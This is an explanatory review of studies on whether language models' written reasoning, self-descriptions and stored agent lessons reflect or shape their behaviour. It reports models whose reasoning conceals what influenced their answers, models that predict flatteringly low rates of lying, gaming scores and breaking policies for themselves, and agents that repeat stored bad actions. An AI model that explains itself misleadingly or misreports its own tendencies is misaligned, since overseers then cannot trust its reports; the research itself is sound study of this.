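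Research suggests that how early a model settles on an answer depends largely on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from the models' internal activity. On questions that mostly needed recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model once its answer seemed settled cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it cut only 30%, because the models needed more of the reasoning to reach their answers.

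Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the dependence directly on three small models. They took questions a model had answered correctly, made one step of its reasoning false, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table gives the share of cases in which the model followed the false step to a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | Exam knowledge | Hard reasoning |
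|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma could nearly always do the school maths whatever its reasoning said, so the written steps had little influence on its answers. On harder tasks it depended on them much more. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder kind of arithmetic, Gemma followed the error in 64.5% of cases, which suggests that the type of task alone doesn't explain the difference. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels, though 24% was still higher than on the easier tasks. The DeepSeek model, which learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model, followed errors far less often and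 didn't show the same steady rise as tasks got harder.

Training also affected how much models relied on their reasoning in other tests. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions on common sense, analytical skills and science before and after reasoning. Models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The low figures could mean that the reasoning only justified a first answer, but a model might also have considered an alternative and rejected it.

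Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied how an agent chooses its moves in a simple game where it crosses a grid, picks up a key and unlocks a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to name a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning, so about half of the text came after the agent had, in effect, chosen. Where the text explicitly announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically more than 500 tokens (short pieces of text) earlier.

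### A reason invented for one choice can govern the next

Reasons written after a choice may still affect what an agent does later, and several of these experiments provide evidence on whether they do.

Okcu and colleagues pasted the agent's reasoning for one move in the game into a different decision, where the agent had originally made another move. The pasted text therefore couldn't be a record of how the agent would have decided the new case. Even so, the agent gave the move that fitted the pasted reasoning an average probability of about 60 to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning was included, and gave its original move 13 to 17%. Adding one sentence saying that the agent's second-favourite move was correct could also change its choice, while a neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases.

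*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for complete reasoning. On ten problems, a model answered correctly without written reasoning but wrote reasoning that led to a wrong answer. When the researchers put that reasoning back into its input, it gave the wrong answer all ten times. Ten problems is a very small sample, and the model had to answer immediately after the reasoning, with no room to recalculate. The models in Jia and Mu's experiment had that room, which may be why they so often recovered from a false step in easy maths.

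However, models don't follow just any text. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes an experiment that paired school maths problems with reasoning from unrelated problems. Models still answered a fair number correctly, which suggests that they often ignored the irrelevant reasoning. An invented reason is different because the model writes it to fit the choice, so a later reader will find it relevant.

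Reasoning can also influence a model's answer without mentioning what prompted it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and examined cases where this changed the model's answer. In two of the models that had learned by imitation, the reasoning often didn't mention the professor, yet confidence in the professor's answer rose as the reasoning went on. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, even though it was misleading about why the models chose it. By contrast, a model trained with reinforcement learning openly mentioned the hint, but its confidence was already high before the reasoning began and hardly changed.

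People show the effect over longer periods. Wu cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues in which people who had accepted a swapped face carried the false preference into later choices. Wu also cites a 2013 study by Hall and colleagues in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. Neither study separates the effect of the reasons people invented from the effect of simply believing they had made the choice. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues separated the two by secretly reversing some of people's answers about political issues, then asking one group only to confirm the answers and another group to argue for them as well. Both groups still leaned towards the false answers a week later, but the shift was considerably larger in the group that had made up arguments, so the invented reasons had an effect of their own.

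The evidence from models is narrower. In these experiments, the text affected an answer to the question it was about, usually within one conversation. Repeating "8" when someone asks about a secret choice is also much easier than applying a rule to a new task. The results show that a text can affect what a model does next even when its origin is accidental or false, but not how well a model would apply an invented rule to different work in a later session.

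These results suggest looking for such an effect where the agent's preference is weak. In the grid game, the sentence recommending the second-favourite move always succeeded when the agent gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, but in only 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. Wu's models were also more likely to accept a false attribution when their first preference was weak.

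Suppose a coding agent has no strong preference between two software libraries and picks one largely by chance. When asked why, it writes in its notes that this library is better maintained, though it never checked. In the next session, the agent reads the note and still has no strong preference, so it will probably choose the same library for the reason in the note. But the agent nearly always asks before it deletes files, so a note giving an invented reason for asking would have little effect on what it does.

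## Do agents' descriptions of themselves predict what they do?

Identity files often contain general claims, such as "I'm careful with other people's data". A model that invents reasons for single choices might still describe its general tendencies correctly, just as someone can be wrong about why they missed a train but know that they're usually late. Researchers test this by asking models to describe themselves and comparing the descriptions with the models' measured behavior.

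Most of these studies report a correlation ($r$), which is 1 if the behaviour rises exactly in step with the description, 0 if the description doesn't help predict the behaviour, and negative if the two move in opposite directions. For comparison, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people's stated intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about 0.47, while broad personality traits rarely predict specific behaviour at better than 0.20.

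### Questionnaires and behaviour

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote the statements as claims about the advice a model gives, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented", and turned each into several short dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Each of 25 models rated how much it agreed with the statements and advised the user in each dilemma 20 times. To compare the ratings with the advice, the researchers used only dilemmas that divided people, so that a model couldn't simply recognise an obviously right answer.

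All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the dilemmas make the impulsive option. How the models rank against each other is better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models did often didn't show more of it in their advice. When a single model agreed more strongly with a statement, its advice didn't reliably fit that statement better, and for several traits the relationship was negative. The researchers chart these results but give no correlation coefficients. They also measured only advice to users, which may differ from what an agent does with its own tools.

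Psychologists wrote those questionnaires for people, so they may measure the wrong traits for chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times, in a new conversation each time, and grouped the answers into five traits. The models then replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three of the 25 models rated the full set, though none rated replies from its own developer's models. The table gives the correlations between the models' scores.

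| Trait | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model judges | Human raters and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
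| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models described themselves in almost the same way every time, but that consistency doesn't make the descriptions accurate. Their self-descriptions had a correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this, because even a perfect self-description would have had a correlation of between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest example, since it's the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

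Verbosity looks like an exception, but with 25 models the uncertainty runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the models' self-rated verbosity was only weakly related to how many words they wrote (0.12). The results for responsiveness suggest caution about using other models to check self-descriptions. Other models' ratings agreed fairly well with the self-descriptions (0.53), while people reading the same kind of replies mostly disagreed with them. Contreras treats that difference as suggestive because, with so few models, he can't rule out that the self-reports, the people's ratings and the model judges' ratings all reflected one shared trait with different amounts of noise. He also points out that a model may answer a survey differently from how it chats. Even between two kinds of survey question about the same traits, the models' rankings were unrelated.

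### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

Most chatbots are polite, so a model that calls itself polite will probably be right even if it knows nothing about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed the comparisons in *Strangers to Themselves* to expose such guesses. They ran nine tests of behaviour, including lying under pressure, gaming a scoring system and breaking policies while using tools, on nine models, and tested three of the models both with and without written reasoning. Each test measured the rate of a behaviour under many conditions. For example, one measured how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each exam subject. The model then had to predict those rates.

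When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35). The best predictor was the other models' measured behaviour (0.53).

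Similarity between the models doesn't explain this, because most of the measurable variation on the tests of policy-breaking was specific to each model. The models mostly failed to predict what was distinctive about their own behaviour, and the leading ones weren't detectably better at it than the smaller ones. The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was a more flattering prediction. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

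A model's predictions improved a little, to 0.19, when it read its own measured results from other conditions. Another model that read the same results reached 0.28. An agent that keeps logs could therefore describe itself more accurately, but so could anyone else with access to the logs. Blandfort and Pawar didn't study identity files. If their results carry over, a model that writes its own SOUL.md without consulting records will mostly describe a typical AI assistant that behaves slightly better than it does.

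### The same session and a separate one

Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about themselves with what the models then did in a task. They gave the task either in the same conversation as the questions or in a separate one, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

The researchers used 11 models and four tasks. They asked each model about the task itself, for example whether it agreed with "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Each set of questions came in two versions based on opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. They ran every model under 54 combinations of question version, system prompt and sampling settings. Their correlations therefore compare each model with itself across runs, whereas those of Contreras compare different models. A correlation is high if the model acted more carefully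 in the runs where it stated a stronger intention to be careful.

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence in factual answers) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (changing an answer when someone disagrees) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias (stereotyped word associations) | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same session, the first two of these matched or exceeded the human benchmark. General personality questions predicted behavior far less well, reaching at most 0.07 on the first three tasks. For implicit bias, the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were in both arrangements.

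The sycophancy result is the most relevant to agents' notes. When the model acts in the same session, its earlier answers are part of its input. If it has just written that it will stick to its own judgement and then does so, it may be following what it wrote. The words would then have caused the behaviour, and the match would not be evidence that the model can describe its existing tendencies accurately. If it could, its answers should also have predicted its behaviour in a separate session.

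Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether the descriptions or the behaviour had changed between the two arrangements. Models' descriptions of their sycophancy stayed fairly consistent (0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in one arrangement didn't predict their behaviour in the other (−0.02). On implicit bias, behaviour was almost identical in both (0.98). The comparison is rather like a removal test, and taking the text away seems to have changed how the models responded to disagreement, but it hardly affected their stereotyped associations.

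However, a separate session removes the researchers' questions as well as the model's answers. The researchers observed that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, so the wording of the questions could have influenced behaviour even if the answers did not. Keeping the questions and swapping the answers would separate their effects. The result for Qwen3 235B is also puzzling. If the text had simply stopped having an influence, the model's behaviour in the two arrangements should have been unrelated, but the correlation was −0.96.

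The models also varied widely around this average. Across all the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept most of its agreement between self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions (0.75 to 0.65), and Llama 3.3 70B's agreement rose (0.38 to 0.66). The other nine models ended up near zero or below. Giving the models a character to play, from a set of 30 written descriptions, mostly made their self-reports more consistent between sessions, but it didn't restore the match with behaviour in any of the nine. The characters may still have changed what the models did, but the self-reports didn't track any such change.

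An identity file puts the agent's earlier words back into its input, which makes a new session more like the shared one in this experiment. So the correlation of −0.07 is a poor guide to how an agent will behave after reading its own claim that it stands firm, though it is a better guide to whether the claim was true when the agent wrote it.

### Models that can describe what training did to them

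Some evidence suggests that models have a kind of self-knowledge. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, changing their weights by training them further on examples that showed a tendency without naming it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one of these models, trained on risky choices, described its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another case from the study, in which a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". The models couldn't see any examples when they answered, so they couldn't have worked out the tendency by reading their own earlier choices.

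Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested self-descriptions in much finer detail. They gave each of 100 characters a purchase to make, such as a condo for Macbeth, and drew five random weights that set how much the character cared about things like ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character that followed from those weights. The training examples never included the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models couldn't guess his preferences from common sense.

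After training, the researchers used new choices to work out how much weight each model gave to each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state those weights. The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the models without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

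Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) got more mixed results in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a replication that trained open Qwen3 models of several sizes on the same kind of task. All the models learned to choose correctly, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave reports that ran opposite to their choices. Even the largest model learned to make the choices before it could describe them. Early in training, its choices matched the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to give reports.

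Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether the same parts of the network produced the accurate reports and the choices. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, where only one model in each pair reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of the trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and found much more overlap between the two in the accurate models (0.34 against 0.08). They call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A lucky guess about politeness, for example, would be accurate but not grounded.

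A self-report is grounded if the disposition it describes causes it, whereas a stored note is effective if it causes later behaviour. The experiments with fine-tuned models are evidence only for grounding, and even that evidence has a simpler interpretation. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given the models a disposition to report the right weights without looking inward. Training a model to take risks could likewise make it both choose risky bets and use words like "risk-seeking" about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed how small such a change can be. A minimal add-on to the weights was enough to make models describe a trained behaviour, and adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. The models' ability to describe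 their behaviour varied by subject and wasn't universal.

A model's description of itself can also change as training changes its behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that became broadly harmful after training on bad examples rated themselves as more harmful than before, and that the ratings moved back after corrective training. The pattern was clear in models trained on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code.

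These positive results mostly concern narrow tendencies that researchers had just trained into a model. Blandfort and Pawar instead tested tendencies that ordinary models already had, across many situations. When they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour. As a result, the models had partly learned to describe how they used to behave. An agent that writes its own identity file in an ordinary session has had no such training and usually has no such records, so the poor results for ordinary models are a better guide to how accurate the file will be.

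### Accuracy and causal efficacy

An agent's description of itself may be perfectly accurate without influencing the agent at all, or wrong and still influence it a lot. A description counts as accurate here if it matches what the agent does in sessions that load it. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Changing the text would change conduct | Changing the text would not change conduct |
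|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "I use pnpm in this project." The model would otherwise use npm, but it follows the line. | "I'm polite to users." The model is just as polite without the line, because of its training. |
| **Inaccurate** | "I never drop a correct answer because a user objects." The agent drops it in 20 of 100 runs with the line and in 50 without it. | "I keep my replies short." The replies are long, and equally long without the line. |

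The line about pnpm describes the agent accurately only because it changes what the agent does. Before anyone loaded it, the description was false. A researcher who asks whether a self-description is true has to say whether the agent had read it before acting, because that can change the answer.

A small formula shows why a correlation can't tell the columns of the table apart. Suppose that several agents each have a file claiming some degree of caution:

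$$b = d + k\,t$$

Here $b$ is how cautiously an agent behaves, $d$ is how cautiously it would behave without the file, $t$ is how cautious the agent claims to be in the file, and $k$ is how strongly the file influences its behavior. If cautious agents write cautious files, $b$ and $t$ will be correlated even when $k$ is zero. They will also be correlated when $k$ is large, even if the files are unrelated to the agents' defaults.

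A correlation near zero doesn't settle the question either. If the agents that are least cautious by default wrote the most cautious files, the files' effect could offset the difference in defaults and leave no correlation. Or every agent's file might contain the same sentence, "I always ask before deleting anything". That sentence couldn't predict which agents ask more often, but it might still make all of them ask more often than they otherwise would. This is a realistic possibility, because the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study described themselves in much the same terms.

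In the studies by Taubenfeld and colleagues, Contreras, and Blandfort and Pawar, the models' self-descriptions weren't in the input when the researchers measured behaviour, so they couldn't have influenced it. The low correlations therefore show only that $t$ is a poor guide to $d$, not that $k$ is small. In Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy tests, models' statements about themselves didn't predict their behaviour when made in a separate session, but the models behaved differently when the questions and answers were in the input. This is the closest these studies come to showing that an inaccurate description can change conduct, though experiments that edit identity files test the effect more directly.

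The bias toward flattering self-descriptions could therefore do some good once a model's description becomes part of its instructions. An agent that often gives in to pressure may write that it doesn't. If the agent follows that sentence in later sessions, it will give in less often than before. Otherwise its behavior won't change, and its owner will have a reassuring but false description of it.

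## What happens when an agent's stored lessons are altered?

Agents that store lessons from earlier runs are a good test of whether written text changes behaviour, because their designers assume it does. Zhao and colleagues deleted, blanked, garbled or replaced what four such agents had stored, then counted how many tasks the agents still completed. Altering the trajectories (the records of earlier runs) usually lowered the count, but altering the lessons often made little difference, even when only symbols remained.

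### Four agents and nine sets of tasks

ExpeL builds its store on training tasks and doesn't change it afterward. For a new task, it loads a list of lessons and the most similar successful trajectories, up to six for questions about Wikipedia articles and up to two for household or shopping tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps updating its store as it works. It loads the three most similar earlier problems with their answers, along with notes such as heuristics and fragments of code. In G-Memory, a team of agents shares a store of lessons, trajectories people selected in advance, and trajectories from the team's own runs. ReasoningBank loads only the three lessons that best match the task, without any trajectories.

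The nine environments are four sets of knowledge questions (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro), two sets of math problems (AIME 2024 and Game of 24), a text-based household simulator (ALFWorld), and two benchmarks of simulated websites (WebShop and WebArena). No agent ran on all nine. The February 2026 preprint covers ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. In the abstract for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the work, Zhao and colleagues report thirteen.

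One of the questions is why the wife of a Russian grand duke died. For this question, ExpeL loads the record of an earlier one, in which the agent looked up two men and answered which had died first. It also loads lessons, including one about looking up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

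The table shows how a G-Memory team running on the largest Qwen3 model did on the 134 household tasks.

| What the agents read | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Trajectories and lessons intact | 78.4% |
| Selected trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| The team's own trajectories blanked | 71.6% |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |

The team completed one fewer task out of 134 when every lesson was replaced with symbols. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points between two completion rates on 134 tasks, so the test could have missed a modest effect of the lessons. The fall from blanking the team's own trajectories could also be due to chance, but the fall of 30.6 points is much too large for that. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet showed the same general asymmetry with GPT-4o, as did ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of very different sizes. The larger Qwen3 models completed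 more tasks but didn't depend noticeably more on the lessons.

Irrelevant trajectories could have distracted the agents, but success also fell substantially on most tasks when Zhao and colleagues deleted the trajectories altogether.

The garbled lessons are a weaker test than they sound. The researchers say they inverted causes and replaced verbs, but their printed example mostly swaps a few words for error tags, and the advice about checking the exact name is still easy to read. The symbols and the remarks about art don't have this problem, because nothing in them could help with the task.

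The asymmetry may also have a benign explanation. A lesson summarises earlier runs, so a model that can read those runs may not need it.

### Nonsense in place of ReasoningBank's lessons

The researchers can test that explanation with ReasoningBank because its lessons are the agent's only experience. They ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of WebArena tasks, which involve a shop, website administration, a discussion forum and a map.

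Deleting the lessons lowered the success rate in all four groups. Google Research's article *ReasoningBank* also reports that success on WebArena was 8.3% higher with the system than for an agent with no memory. But when Zhao and colleagues kept the heading and replaced the lessons under it with garbled text, irrelevant remarks or symbols, the agent did almost as well as with the real lessons, and sometimes slightly better. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results. Removing the lessons therefore hurt performance, but changing what they said made little difference.

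Much of the memory's benefit seems to come from having some text in that place, but a developer who compared the agent only with and without its memory would conclude that it was learning from experience. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent responds to the presence of a block of text or to its format. To test whether the heading matters, they would need to put the same symbols under a different heading, such as one for a list of office holidays.

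The evidence is better at ruling out a large effect of the lessons' content than a small one. Even the largest group has only 187 tasks, so the difference between two success rates has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. If the success rate were three or four points higher with the real lessons than with the nonsense, this experiment could easily have missed it.

### Why the lessons might matter so little

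Zhao and colleagues blame the lessons themselves, the way models process them, and the tasks.

Many lessons are vague or don't fit the situation. To see what harm this does, the researchers examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In 61% to 87% of these cases, depending on the task group, the two Qwen3 models drifted from the user's request towards whatever the lessons were about. Gemini did this in 19% to 45% of its cases. In the rest, it relied on wrong assumptions about the page or stopped before checking its answer.

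In one example, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. A stored lesson advised against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson, reported the visible total, and failed. Without lessons, it opened an order, reported $365.42, and passed. But another example in the same paper dates the order it opened to May 2023, so the agent seems to have passed with a wrong answer. The refund example also fits poorly with the claim that agents disregard lessons, because the agent apparently did what the lesson recommended.

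Even a specific lesson may carry little weight inside the model. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure this with a method called integrated gradients. In its usual form, the method starts from a blank input, moves in small steps to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way. This takes a great deal of computer memory for long inputs, so they used a cheaper substitute. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, $e_i$. The researchers calculated how much a tiny change in these numbers would affect $L$, a measure of how improbable the model finds an output, and averaged the result over the $n$ tokens in a part of the input:

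$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

A high score means the output is sensitive to that part. Across the Qwen3 models, lessons scored low throughout the network and trajectories scored moderately, while the record of the current run scored highest in the later layers. When the researchers blanked the lessons, the score for the empty slot rose in the early layers and then faded, as if the model had briefly processed the slot as potentially useful.

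These scores agree with the success rates but are weak evidence about any single rule. They were taken just before the agent's last action, and a lesson about where to search might have had its effect many steps earlier. Averaging over tokens can hide one decisive word in a long list. The scores also measure the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, which is very different from the effect of replacing "ask" with "don't ask".

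Stored text also has little effect on some kinds of task. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B answered 62 out of 100 correctly with its store intact. When the trajectories or the lessons were altered in seven ways, it answered between 63 and 65. On Musique, a similar set, it answered 48 with the store intact and between 43 and 47 with the alterations. Altering the trajectories had no more effect than altering the lessons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model could rely on what it already knew. That explanation fits Musique poorly, because the model got more than half of those questions wrong. The stored text may not have contained the facts the model lacked.

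### Agents copy similar runs, including bad ones

A model can copy actions from a trajectory, but it has to turn a lesson into an action first. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this copying in three agents. One writes code to query hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent stores tasks with its outputs and reads one to four similar records before a new task.

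Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled the stored ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored outputs. They call this experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the records influence the agent, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. But they also replaced the outputs in the records with correct ones, keeping the same records for each task, and the driving agent immediately did better. When the agent stored every run, or used only a rough check to choose which to store, the gap between its performance with the original and corrected outputs grew as it completed more tasks. Evidently, the stored records were carrying its mistakes into later runs. The improvement came from the records' content, because their place and format stayed the same and only the outputs in them changed.

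The researchers compared several rules for deciding which runs to store, all starting from the same small set of examples.

| Runs added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that an automatic evaluator approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

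The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Choosing what to keep made a very large difference to the hospital agent but hardly affected the network agent. The strictest rule for choosing what to keep requires correct answers, which an agent in ordinary use won't have.

Xiong and colleagues also used the strict check to delete records that had repeatedly led to poor results, which raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% with a smaller store. When they used the automatic evaluator instead, for the network agent, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. In the version published in 2026, they warn that even runs that look correct can mislead later ones.

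An agent's stored runs may therefore compete with its written lessons. Suppose an email agent has stored a run in which it deleted messages without asking, along with a lesson that recommends asking. If it follows past runs more readily than lessons, it may repeat the deletion with a similar inbox. Neither study tested a lesson against a conflicting run, so this is a guess based on two separate results.

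### Lessons that get worse as a model rewrites them

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that bad lessons can do a lot of harm. They would do little if agents disregarded the content of their lessons. The study used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. In these puzzles, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model then went through the same puzzles again, received the correct solution each time, and updated its written lessons after each puzzle.

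After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about half of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that it failed on 54% of them, but in their results they write that it solved 54%, and their chart shows 52.6% solved. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

The drop from 100% exaggerates the damage because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, possibly some of them by luck. Their larger test, with 33 puzzles and ten complete runs, helps correct for this. On a single attempt, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% of the puzzles without memory, 55.1% after one round of updating its lessons, and 38.5% after ten. Lucky selection can't explain the fall between rounds one and ten, since both scores come from later attempts at the same puzzles.

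Zhang's project page for the study, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows how a lesson can get worse. GPT-5-mini wrote a lesson for a puzzle about recolouring the largest object, and the first version gave "max size" as the value to compute. After 50 rewrites, the lesson referred only to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying which attribute. Another lesson, from a simulated science lab, recommended a heat source for tasks that change the state of a substance, though many of those tasks involve cooling or freezing.

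Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the process caused the damage by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricting how it could update its lessons.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added new lessons while reading the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
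| Added new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Much of the loss came from editing existing lessons and from letting them influence new ones. Even the best way of writing lessons did worse than keeping the original records, so the model lost some useful detail the first time it summarised them.

The same pattern appeared in four newer models, which ran in a coding agent that let them inspect, revise and delete their own memory. All four improved before getting worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% without memory to a peak of 40%, then down to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58%, then down to 48%, which was still better than with no memory. In the household simulator, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all its trajectories, and between 58% and 85% with lessons from three published methods.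 But Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with one method's lessons than with trajectories on a set of app-based tasks.

Different kinds of bad text may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Zhao and colleagues. A row of symbols or a remark about art gives the model nothing to act on, so it can behave as it would by default, whereas a degraded lesson still looks relevant and recommends something specific that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the length of the memory probably didn't cause the harm. When they removed from a shopping agent's memory a single set of instructions that had encouraged it to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying, its success rate rose.

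Nonsense lessons therefore can't show how much the agent's choices would have changed with different advice. Zhao and colleagues have no test that consistently replaces lessons with plausible advice to do the opposite.

### What an unchanged success rate can hide

Success rates don't capture some changes in behaviour. For instance, Google Research reports that ReasoningBank reduced the number of steps per task by almost three on a set of programming problems.

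Success rates can also hide how often lessons help with some tasks and hurt with others, and figures from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened often. For the tasks that Gemini completed without lessons but failed with them, the paper gives the share of each type of mistake but not the number of tasks. However, the shares for the shopping group, 45.2%, 32.3% and 22.6%, correspond to 14, 10 and 7 cases out of 31. The same arithmetic for the other groups gives a total of at least 84 tasks out of 584. Since the lessons raised the success rate in every group, more than 84 other tasks must have gone from failure to success. The result therefore changed in at least about 29% of tasks.

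Some of those changes are probably due to chance, and running each version several times would show how many. This comparison is also between real lessons and no lessons. Real lessons and nonsense produced similar success rates, but different tasks could have succeeded in each of those conditions too. The researchers could check by comparing the agent's actions in their records of each run.

Their gradient scores partly address this objection because they measure sensitivity rather than success, but they cover only the agent's last action.

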